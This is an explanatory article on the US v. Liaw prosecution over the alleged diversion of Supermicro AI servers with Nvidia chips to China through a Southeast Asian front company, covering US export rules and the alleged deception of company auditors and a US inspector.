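# The $2.5 Billion Supermicro AI Server Export Case (United States v. Liaw)

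## The chips, the export rules and the companies

*United States v. Liaw* is a criminal case in the federal court in Manhattan about servers built around Nvidia's AI chips. Prosecutors allege that Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer Inc. (Supermicro), conspired with others to send such servers to China without the export licences that US law requires. A Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers allegedly acted as cover. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), dated 8 December, announced a superseding indictment, which replaces the first, against Liaw,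 Chang and a newly charged man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. One of the four has pleaded guilty, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and two are fugitives. Supermicro is not a defendant. The account of what happened to the servers is still largely allegation.

### The servers and the chips inside them

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does a very large number of simple calculations at once, as training and running a large AI model requires. An AI server is a computer built around several GPUs, typically eight, with fast links between them so that they can share the work on one model. Data centres connect hundreds or thousands of these servers. The export rules apply to the servers Supermicro sells because of the chips inside them.

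The indictment names three Nvidia chips, the H100, H200 and B200, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation and calculate at the same speed. The H200 has more memory (141 gigabytes against 80) and reads from it about 40% faster, which helps when an AI model is too large to fit comfortably on a few chips. The B200 belongs to the next generation, Blackwell.

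US regulators compare chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 or H200 performs roughly 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's published specifications, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000. The B200 also reads from its memory faster, at about 8,000 gigabytes a second compared with the H200's 4,800. In 2026, processing performance and memory speed came to distinguish the chips that could go to China from those that could not.

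Chinese developers want these chips because domestic ones are weaker and scarcer, and because most AI software was developed on Nvidia hardware. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) cites an estimate that, without American chip exports to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing capacity as China. The wide range suggests that the estimate is rough, but even the low end would leave Chinese laboratories far behind, and companies in that position will pay well for working servers.

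### The licence rules

Under US export controls, an exporter needs a licence from the Commerce Department before shipping an item on the control list to a destination or buyer that the rules cover. Wilfully shipping without one can be a crime under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, added advanced AI chips to its control list. It required a licence to ship the chips, such as Nvidia's H100, or computers containing them to China. BIS wanted to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance, and it considered AI models trained on such chips useful for designing weapons. The first version of the rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia designed two models with slower links, the A800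 and H800, that it could sell to Chinese customers without a licence.

The October 2023 extension, which took effect on 17 November (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), dropped the data-exchange test and made two changes more relevant to this case. It applied the licence requirement to many more countries that the US government treats as security or proliferation concerns. It also required a licence for exports to any buyer, wherever it was located, if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters were in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

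BIS reviewed licence applications for China itself, which in US export law includes Hong Kong, under a presumption of denial, meaning that it would refuse a licence unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise. All three chips named in the indictment fell under that policy throughout 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that neither the defendants nor Supermicro ever held a licence to send the servers to China.

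The export rules were far looser for Southeast Asia. Vietnam was on the longer list of countries, but Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were not. A locally owned company in Kuala Lumpur could buy the most powerful GPU servers on the market without a licence under the chip rules, provided it meant to keep them. Prosecutors have described the buyer in this case, which they call Company-1, only as a company based in Southeast Asia.

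This openness nearly ended in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new requirements, so the worldwide requirement never took effect in practice. BIS did not impose a licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil until 19 November 2026, when it issued a rule citing the risk of diversion (sending a controlled item to a destination or user other than the declared one). That rule also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule,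 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The retreat of May 2025 left some exporters unsure whether the 2023 ownership test had also been withdrawn. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the test had been in force all along. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) described the guidance as closing an ambiguity. A defendant who had sold to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore might cite that ambiguity in their defence. It would help much less against the central allegation here, that the servers physically went to China, because the licence requirement for China was never in doubt.

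### Reexports, and why the end user matters

The export rules could apply to the servers even if none travelled directly from California to China. Sending a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another is a reexport, which can need a licence just as the first export did. A server assembled in the United States stays under US jurisdiction wherever it goes next. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but they are made with American technology, which is enough to bring them under US control through the foreign direct product rule. An item that only passes through one country on its way to another counts as an export to the final country.

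Prosecutors say Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan. From there, they allege, the servers went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia and then to China in unmarked boxes. The final shipment to China needed a licence even if the earlier shipments did not.

How the rules apply therefore depends on the end user, the party that will use the item, as opposed to a buyer who passes it on. The Supermicro SYS-821GE-TNHR, for example, is a server that holds eight H100s or H200s. (The model comes from a separate smuggling prosecution of March 2026, which CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* covered; Supermicro faces no charge there either.) Suppose that in 2024 Supermicro had an order to deliver one of these servers, fitted with H200s, to a warehouse in Malaysia.

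| Who ordered it | Where it will run | Licence needed in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian-owned data centre company | Malaysia | No |
| The Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company | Malaysia | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| A Malaysian-owned company that will send it on | Shanghai | Yes, with a presumption of denial |

The machine, price and delivery address are the same in each row. An export clerk in San Jose could tell the first order from the last only by what the customer wrote about itself, and has to decide from that paperwork. A false statement about the end user can make a forbidden sale look like one that needs no permission. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and executives of Company-1 prepared false documents presenting Company-1 as the end user.

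### The later opening for the H200

US policy on one of the three chips changed after the period covered by the March indictment. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to "approved customers" in China, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the formal change on 15 January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and the older H100 are below both limits, while the B200 is above both.

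An applicant for an export licence must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received. The Chinese recipient must screen its own users to prevent unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment before it leaves. The government also charges a 25% tariff on the chips when they enter the United States on their way to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

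Trade started slowly and may already be over. Kessler told Congress in July that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026); by then Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, was rationing permission to import. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carried her remarks, also cited a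 Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

The rule that took effect in January 2026 does not permit what the defendants are accused of doing. It is not retroactive, and the purchases in the March indictment date from 2024 and 2025. Exporters also still need a licence. The rule only made BIS readier to grant one, and prosecutors say nobody in this case had one. The easing covers only exports from the United States. Reexports of the same chips to China still face a presumption of denial, as the law firm Covington (2026) highlights in its summary of the rule, so even today the easing would not cover a server shipped from a Southeast Asian warehouse. Some of the servers also allegedly held B200s, which no version of the policy has opened to China. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia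 AI Servers* lists both B200 and H200 machines among those that prosecutors say went to China in April and May 2025.

The change may still help a defence lawyer argue that the offence was less serious, because the government that called these transfers an unacceptable security risk later took a 25% cut of similar ones. That argument has some force for the H200 and very little for the B200.

### Supermicro between Nvidia and the data centre

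Nvidia designs the GPUs but leaves much of the building of complete servers to other companies. Supermicro is one of these, and it competes with larger firms such as Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. For its big AI machines, it typically takes a board on which Nvidia has already linked eight GPUs, adds ordinary processors, networking, power and cooling, and sells the result to cloud companies and data centre operators. It has plants in the United States and facilities in Taiwan. DigiTimes put Supermicro's purchases at roughly 9% of Nvidia's revenue in March 2026.

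For most of this period, demand for these chips exceeded supply, so server makers could not order as many as they could sell. Nvidia decided how many each customer got, and it publishes no formula for this. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to customers whose data centres were not ready. By that logic, a server maker is in a better position to ask for more chips if it has firm orders from customers with the buildings and power to use the machines.

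Supermicro then had to divide what it received among its customers, and Company-1 needed both a share and export-compliance clearance. Prosecutors allege that the false paperwork was meant to get Supermicro to approve the "server allocations" for Company-1. Liaw was senior vice president of business development and sat on the board, while Chang ran part of the Taiwan office through which the servers passed.

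## How the servers were ordered and shipped, 2023 to 2025

### The three original defendants

Liaw founded Supermicro in 1993 with Sara Liu and Charles Liang, who was its chief executive when the case began. Liaw left after an accounting scandal in 2018 and returned in stages, as a business development adviser in May 2021, a full-time senior executive in August 2022 and a director in December 2023 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*). The sales at issue in the March indictment began the following year. Prosecutors did not accuse Liang or Liu of wrongdoing.

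| Defendant | Age and citizenship | Job | Role prosecutors allege | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | 71, United States | Co-founder, director and senior vice president of business development | Told Company-1 what to order and pressed for quick shipment | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | 53, Taiwan | Manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office | Directed orders with Liaw and helped to produce false leases | Fugitive |
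| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | 44, Taiwan | Outside broker | "Fixer" who worked with Liaw, Chang and other brokers | Pleaded guilty |

Prosecutors and Supermicro have described Chang's job differently. In March the U.S. Department of Justice called him a general manager in the Taiwan office. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), released on the day of the arrests, called him "a sales manager in Taiwan". By December the US Attorney in Manhattan, Jamie McDonald, was also referring to "one of its sales managers", according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The title affects how senior the alleged scheme looks, since a general manager runs an office and a sales manager looks after customers. Supermicro, which presents itself as a victim of the defendants, has a reason to prefer the lesser title, but the prosecutors' later wording suggests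 that it may also be accurate.

It is also unclear whether Chang has entered a plea. He had pleaded not guilty by May, according to Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). But the Justice Department listed him as a fugitive in both March and December, and a federal defendant normally has to appear in court to enter a plea.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea establishes his own guilt, but it does not prove that Liaw or Chang knew where the servers were going.

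### The route of an order

In an ordinary sale the customer decides what to buy, and the manufacturer decides whether to supply it. Prosecutors allege that in this case two of the manufacturer's own managers told the customer what to order. Drawn from the March account by the U.S. Department of Justice, the alleged course of an order was roughly this:

1. A broker with customers in China works out with Liaw or Chang how many servers those customers want.
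2. Liaw and Chang direct executives of Company-1 to place a purchase order with Supermicro, as if Company-1 wanted the servers for itself.
3. The defendants and the executives prepare false records showing Company-1 as the end user, so that Supermicro will approve the allocation.
4. Supermicro assembles the servers, often in the United States, and ships them to its facilities in Taiwan.
5. The servers go from Taiwan to Company-1, elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
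6. A shipping and logistics company repacks them in unmarked boxes.
7. The boxes go to China.

Supermicro has facilities in both the United States and Taiwan, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis noted in their Reuters report on the charges, and a lawful order from a Southeast Asian customer could have taken the same route to Company-1's warehouse. Evidence that a server passed through Taiwan therefore does little to prove the charges. These orders would differ from lawful ones in the instruction to Company-1 at the start, the false records, and the repacking and onward shipment at the end.

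Prosecutors allege that Chang helped to produce false lease agreements to suggest that Company-1 had enough data centre space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. A company that buys AI servers for its own use needs a data centre with enough power to run them. An eight-GPU H200 server can draw about 10 kilowatts and a B200 server about 14, according to Nvidia's published specifications, so a thousand servers need 10 to 14 megawatts before cooling. A buyer without a data centre of that size would have trouble explaining a very large order. The leases could be important at trial, because a manager who helped to fake them could not defend himself by saying that he believed what the customer told him about its plans.

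Prosecutors allege that the servers were repacked after Supermicro had handed them over, to hide what was in the boxes on the way to China. This left Company-1 without the machines it was supposed to be running, so the defendants allegedly filled its warehouses with dummy servers when inspectors came.

Prosecutors have described the defendants' private communications in general terms. They allege that Liaw, Chang and Sun used encrypted messaging apps to discuss with brokers and Company-1 executives how many servers to order, where in China to send them, and how to hide the scheme from Supermicro's compliance staff and the US authorities. If Liaw himself took part in messages naming Chinese delivery addresses, he would find it very hard to argue that he believed Company-1 was a genuine end user. The messages from him that have become public are less direct.

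The money for the servers allegedly passed through financial institutions in the Southern District of New York, which includes Manhattan. This gives prosecutors there a local connection to a case about a California company's sales to a buyer in Asia.

Supermicro equipment had reached a sanctioned country through an intermediary before. Gerut reports that in 2006 the company pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran and paid a $150,000 fine. According to the Commerce Department's charging document, servers, motherboards and computer cases had gone to Iran on six occasions through a distributor in Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates. The penalties were small, and the authorities named none of the three founders. Supermicro also set up an internal export control programme before the government formally brought charges. The alleged conspirators in the present case would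 have needed elaborate paperwork largely because they had to get orders past a compliance department. The older case does not show whether Liaw is guilty of this one, but it makes it harder for anyone senior at Supermicro to claim that they had never thought about the risk of a distributor passing equipment on.

### Company-1 and the customers in China

Prosecutors did not name Company-1 or any Chinese customer in the March indictment. Two months later Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Company-1 was OBON Corp., a little-known Bangkok company, and that the e-commerce and AI group Alibaba was one of several final customers. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). US authorities had not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba of wrongdoing, and the prosecutors'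 office declined to comment.

OBON was part of Thailand's effort to build its own AI industry. In May 2024 it announced that it would install Nvidia servers in a small data centre in Bangkok to help launch Siam AI, a cloud company that later became Nvidia's first official cloud partner in the country. Siam AI's chief executive, Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, a nephew of the former prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra, had run OBON until at least May 2024. He told Bloomberg that he left OBON when he launched Siam AI, that he could not comment on the suspicions about OBON, and that Siam AI was not involved. Bloomberg could not reach OBON. The phone number on its website no longer worked, and staff at the building where it had its office turned a reporter away.

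Import records provide some evidence, beyond the accounts of unnamed people, that Company-1 is OBON. Bloomberg obtained the records from Big Trade Data, a commercial database, and they cover the customs category that includes AI servers. OBON's imports fell steeply around October 2024, when, according to the indictment, Supermicro paused shipments to Company-1 for an audit. They picked up in 2025, climbed steeply in April and May, and had slowed again before another audit in August.

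The October fall is better evidence that OBON was Company-1 than the rise in April and May. Many buyers in Southeast Asia had reason to hurry orders in the spring of 2025 because they expected new export restrictions, but the general market is less likely to explain a sharp drop that coincided with Supermicro's pause. The records bear only on whether OBON was Company-1 and on what it brought into Thailand, and do not show that anything left for China.

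The identification of OBON is plausible and partly corroborated, but there is less evidence for the claim about Alibaba. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources and cited no shipping document or payment connecting Alibaba to the servers. Alibaba denied having any business relationship with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers in the case, and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

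Prosecutors named one buyer in December 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a newly charged defendant, used his own companies to place orders for a company called Megaspeed and for customers in China.

### The rush to ship before May 2025

The most specific public evidence against Liaw is a set of messages from the indictment, which Gerut quotes. In January 2025, after the US government announced new restrictions on AI chips, Liaw texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A few days later he wrote, "We can ship all your 512 x B200 by Feb", and again urged the executive to "run fast" before May 13.

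The restrictions were the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licence requirement that never took effect. Gerut attributes it to the Trump administration, but the Biden administration announced it on 13 January 2025. It gave exporters 120 days to prepare, a period that ends on 13 May if counted from the announcement. The official compliance date was 15 May because the government published the rule on 15 January. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule on 13 May.

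In January, though, the deadline looked real, and it meant that the sale to Company-1, which had seemed to need no licence, would require one. BIS officials, and not only Supermicro's compliance staff, would then have seen Company-1's stated plans in the licence application. A supplier using Company-1 as a front would have had a strong reason to ship as much as possible before the deadline.

Honest server makers and data centre companies also had good reason to move deliveries forward, and a sales executive who told a real customer to beat a regulatory deadline would have been doing his job. Neither message, as quoted, mentions China. Liaw's lawyers can fairly say that the texts show urgency about a rule that had not yet taken effect and do not reveal where he thought the servers would end up.

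The size of the January order is open to interpretation. Gerut takes "512 x B200" to mean 512 GPUs, which would fill 64 eight-GPU servers. If Liaw meant 512 servers, the order would have included 4,096 GPUs and been worth eight times as much. Gerut's reading is natural because buyers often count AI equipment in GPUs, but it would make this order a small part of Company-1's purchases.

Later messages bear more directly on what Liaw knew. In March 2025 the executive sent him a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." According to the indictment, Liaw tried to reassure him and then kept asking about GPU orders. In August a broker sent Liaw a link to a Justice Department announcement of arrests for AI chip smuggling. Liaw replied with sobbing-face emojis, and prosecutors say he kept working with Chang and Sun.

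The March message is awkward for the defence because a customer installing the servers in its own data centre would have had little reason to be alarmed by a story about other people's smuggling. An executive in charge of sales might have been expected to ask why this customer was alarmed. The emojis could mean fear of being caught, sympathy, or a joke in poor taste. Prosecutors selected these lines from longer conversations, and the rest could make them look more or less incriminating to a jury. The lines are much weaker evidence of knowledge than the messages about Chinese delivery locations that prosecutors say they have.

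### Two totals: $2.5 billion and $510 million

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025, and this is the figure most often attached to the case. Prosecutors have specifically said that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China, over about three weeks from late April to mid-May 2025. Press reports have often confused the two figures. Gerut, for instance, describes the charge as a conspiracy to smuggle about $2.5 billion worth of GPUs in servers.

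This shorthand has some basis. Prosecutors accuse the three men of conspiring to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers, as CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* notes, and they portray Company-1 as a front throughout. A conspiracy charge concerns what people agreed to do, so the government does not have to trace every machine. But Company-1 might have kept some servers, or sold some within Southeast Asia, and the published figures do not show how many. The $510 million is also a minimum. It excludes servers assembled outside the United States, some of which are counted in the $2.5 billion, and everything diverted before late April or after mid-May.

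Purchases of $2.5 billion over two years average about $72 million every three weeks. The servers allegedly diverted to China during three weeks in the spring of 2025 were worth about seven times that, or roughly a fifth of the two-year total.

Company-1 did not buy at a steady rate. Sources agree that by mid-2024 it was Supermicro's 11th-ranked customer, accounting for just under $100 million in revenue. Gerut gives that figure for all of fiscal 2024, while Bloomberg gives it for the quarter that ended in June 2024. Both periods ended on the same day, which may explain the discrepancy. In either case, most of the $2.5 billion came later. Shipments stopped in August 2025, when BIS asked for a hold on all deliveries to Company-1.

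If about $2.4 billion of the purchases fell in the 14 months from July 2024 to August 2025, the average for three weeks rises to roughly $120 million, and the spring surge was a little over four times the normal rate. This is probably the fairer comparison, and it still shows a pronounced peak just before the deadline in Liaw's messages. The timing supports the prosecutors' claim that he was hurrying to beat the new rule, though a genuine buyer in a hurry would have produced a similar peak. A genuine buyer would not have shipped the servers to China, but the public evidence for those shipments is still limited to the prosecutors' allegations and Sun's plea.

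Company-1 accounted for 5% of Supermicro's revenue from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). That share is consistent with the prosecutors' total of $2.5 billion if Supermicro's sales over the period were about $50 billion.

The number of servers is less certain, because it depends on the price of each server and the mix of chips. A rough estimate could use $300,000 for an eight-GPU H200 server and $500,000 for a B200 server, which are round market figures for 2025, not prices from the case.

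| | If all were H200 servers | If all were B200 servers |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion (bought by Company-1) | about 8,300 servers, 67,000 GPUs | about 5,000 servers, 40,000 GPUs |
| $510 million (allegedly diverted in three weeks) | about 1,700 servers, 14,000 GPUs | about 1,000 servers, 8,000 GPUs |

The true numbers probably lie between the columns, since the orders included both kinds. Fewer machines could still provide more computing power, because 40,000 B200s outperform 67,000 H200s by more than a third on the US government's measure of processing performance.

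Official descriptions offer only a loose check on these estimates. The U.S. Department of Justice's national version of the March announcement quotes James Barnacle, head of the FBI's New York office, as referring to "hundreds of servers" diverted to Chinese customers. The Manhattan prosecutors' version quotes him as saying "significant quantities" instead. Hundreds would be too few even for the three weeks in spring, unless each server cost more than half a million dollars. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of dummy servers to stand in for the real ones, a number that fits the estimates better.

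Running all the servers Company-1 bought would have taken about 70 to 85 megawatts, not counting cooling. If Company-1 was OBON, the small Bangkok data centre it announced in 2024 could have housed only a fraction of them.

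## How company auditors and US inspectors were deceived

### The holds on Company-1's orders

As Company-1's purchases grew, Supermicro's compliance staff began audits and placed holds on shipments. A hold stops an order from leaving while staff check the customer. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang took steps to remove the holds and undermine the audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Neither man has admitted this.

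Company-1 made nearly all of its purchases after mid-2024, and that growth alone justified a hold. A company whose purchases grow that fast is either opening data centres very quickly or passing the machines to somebody else, and export compliance staff are responsible for finding out which.

A request to release a hold is weak evidence by itself, because sales executives at any exporter argue with compliance staff about delayed orders, and Liaw's job was to bring in business. It points to a crime only if the person making it knew that the customer's answers were false. Prosecutors attribute most of the specific steps to Chang, who allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see, arranged for a sympathetic auditor and helped produce false leases. Liaw may not have needed to do anything so elaborate, because he was a founder and director. Any employee who held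 up Company-1's servers was delaying an order that a board member wanted to ship.

### What the leases were for

Before releasing a hold, compliance staff needed some reason to believe that Company-1 would run the servers itself. Data centre companies often rent their space, so a supplier might reasonably ask to see a lease, which can show that the customer has the right to use a specific hall with a given supply of electricity. Chang allegedly helped to fake leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough space and power for all the servers it was buying.

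The 512 B200s that Liaw offered in January 2025, if he was counting GPUs, would have needed only about 0.9 megawatts of power, which many commercial data centres could supply. The servers that allegedly went to China during three weeks that spring would have needed roughly 14 to 17 megawatts, not counting cooling. At four servers to a rack, which is common for air-cooled machines of this size, Company-1's full $2.5 billion of purchases would have filled roughly 1,250 to 2,100 racks.

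A lack of data centre space is one of the better signs that a buyer is not the end user. A real user without space would own servers that earn nothing and lose value whenever Nvidia releases a new generation, while a reseller doesn't need to run them. A false lease hides that sign from anyone reviewing the file.

Even a genuine lease does not show that there are any servers in the building. A sceptical compliance officer could have phoned the landlord or asked for electricity bills, but both checks depend on honest people at the data centre. In a separate Taiwanese case about Supermicro servers, Focus Taiwan reported that prosecutors indicted a project manager at Chief Telecom, which rents out space for servers.

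### The "friendly" auditor of late 2024

Supermicro's compliance team began an audit of Company-1 in late 2024, and shipments paused around October. Prosecutors allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, whom Supermicro employed, to carry out the on-site inspection, as Gerut reports. The purpose was to avoid scrutiny of the data centres where the servers were supposed to be, according to DigiTimes. A lease gave Company-1 an address to put in its file, but a careful visit to that address would have exposed the deception.

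"Friendly" could describe an auditor who took a bribe, one who knew Chang and did not ask hard questions, or one who was merely easygoing. The difference matters to Chang's defence because choosing a lenient auditor for an honest customer would be poor practice but not smuggling. Prosecutors have not announced charges against the auditor.

This person checked export compliance, not Supermicro's accounts. The company's financial auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), resigned in October 2024, around the time of the pause, and wrote that it could no longer rely on management. BDO USA replaced it the following month. No public evidence connects either firm with the inspection of Company-1.

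EY's resignation led to another review of Supermicro's exports. The board appointed a new director, Susie Giordano, who worked with the law firm Cooley and a forensic firm to examine 11 export transactions that EY had noted. According to the company, she found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls or knew that products might reach a prohibited user. *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) points out that the alleged scheme was partly under way that year.

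Both accounts can be true. Eleven transactions are very few for a company with annual sales of about $15 billion, and there is no public evidence that any of them involved Company-1. Giordano also examined whether the shipments had complied with the law when they left. A delivery to a Southeast Asian company with convincing end-user papers would have looked lawful then, even if the customer planned to send the servers to Shanghai.

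Supermicro had a further warning in December. Reuters and The Information reported that Nvidia had asked its large distributors, including Supermicro, to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia and confirm that they still had their servers. The Commerce Department had asked Nvidia to find out how its chips were getting into China. *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), a shareholder lawsuit against Supermicro by the City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System, cites these reports. The audit of Company-1 seems to have started before Nvidia's request, and no public document links the two.

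The audit, whatever it found, did not stop the sales for long. By January 2025 Liaw was promising Company-1 delivery of the 512 B200s by February. If prosecutors are right, the failure to stop the sales at this point was the most consequential in the sequence, because the $510 million worth of servers that went to China that spring had not yet shipped.

### The August 2025 audit

Supermicro's second audit, in August 2025, was more rigorous, and the defendants allegedly prepared for it on a larger scale. Prosecutors say that the defendants filled Company-1's rented warehouses with dummy servers, non-working replicas of Supermicro machines, because the real ones had already gone to China. Sun allegedly planned for about 100 people, forklift operators, meals, and a 20-person shuttle bus between the workers' hotel and the warehouse.

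Prosecutors allege that one of the compliance auditors was "off-site enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense while Sun supplied photos and videos of the staged servers, according to Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*. Scannell's wording implies that there was more than one auditor, so the servers may have been staged for others who walked through the warehouses. The pictures may also have needed to satisfy colleagues at Supermicro who would review the file later.

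Afterwards Sun texted Liaw that the audit had run smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and was placing new orders within days, Gerut reports, citing the indictment. The reply would be damning if Liaw knew that the servers were in China, but a salesman who did not know could also have written it after a large customer passed an inspection.

Gerut writes of "hundreds" of dummy servers, while the U.S. Department of Justice alleges "thousands". Sun's count supports the higher figure if most of the units were fake, but some may have been real.

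The count should also have led the auditors to ask about the rest of Company-1's purchases. At roughly $300,000 to $500,000 each, 2,107 real machines would have been worth between $630 million and $1.05 billion, about a quarter to two-fifths of what Company-1 bought. Company-1 may have told the auditors that the other servers were elsewhere, or the audit may have covered only certain deliveries. To detect a shortage, the auditors would have had to compare their count with a list of everything shipped.

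The leases were supposed to show that Company-1 had room to run its servers, yet in August more than 2,000 of them were apparently sitting boxed in warehouses during a worldwide shortage. Construction delays and late power connections do leave honest buyers in that position. But if the machines had been real, running them would have taken 21 to 29 megawatts, and an auditor could reasonably have asked to see the data hall intended for them.

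The Justice Department published photographs that it says show some of the dummies. The photographs support the allegation that somebody set out rows of equipment, but a good replica is hard to tell from a real server in a photograph. The replicas themselves, or testimony from workers who moved them, would be stronger proof.

Opinions of Supermicro's compliance staff depend on how much of this deception they could have detected. David Rybicki, a white-collar defence lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that the allegations described "serious compliance failures" and a "Potemkin warehouse", a false front built to impress visitors. He said the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. In a letter that Supermicro (2026) published after the arrests, its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that the schemes had "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team".

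Liang's description fits the employees who placed the holds and received false documents in response, but it poorly describes an auditor who accepted entertainment from the company under audit, if that allegation is true. Rybicki's criticism is a little too broad, since the compliance team had enough doubts to stop shipments and order two audits. It failed by letting the people with an interest in the sale influence who did the checks and what they saw.

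### The December 2025 inspection

The US government also had doubts by then. BIS had asked for a hold on all deliveries to Company-1 in August, and in December it sent an officer to carry out a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Sun and Liaw could not influence this check as they could a Supermicro audit, because they could not choose a friendly officer or send photographs in place of a visit.

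Prosecutors say that Sun and Broker-1, an unnamed broker, therefore prepared the dummies more carefully. They allegedly took dummy servers out of their boxes, including some from the August audit. They then used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, which they attached to the boxes and the dummies. Warm air softens the glue on a sticker, so it comes off in one piece and can be reused. Finally, they packed the dummies back into Supermicro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

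The serial numbers connect a particular machine to a particular sale. An officer with a list of Supermicro's shipments could compare it with the numbers in the warehouse and find any dummy whose number was missing or wrong. Labelling the machine as well as its box would also help deceive an officer who opened a few boxes. The relabelling suggests that the numbers on the dummies in August would not have passed in December, perhaps because the officer was checking different shipments.

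Sun then allegedly met the officer in person, introduced himself as "Michael", said he worked for Company-1's law firm, and answered questions about the servers, Gerut reports. If he had given his real name, the officer could have discovered that he was a contractor on the supplier's side of the sale. A genuine customer would have had its own staff to explain where its servers were and what they were for.

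Sun's guilty plea makes this episode better supported than the earlier ones. One of his four counts was conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was not among the three charges announced in March. But AsiaOne attributes the staging and the false statements to the indictment, and does not quote Sun admitting to them in court. The December 2026 charges also include using dummy servers to pass US inspections, according to AFP's *US indicts Megaspeed intermediary in Chinese Nvidia chip scam*.

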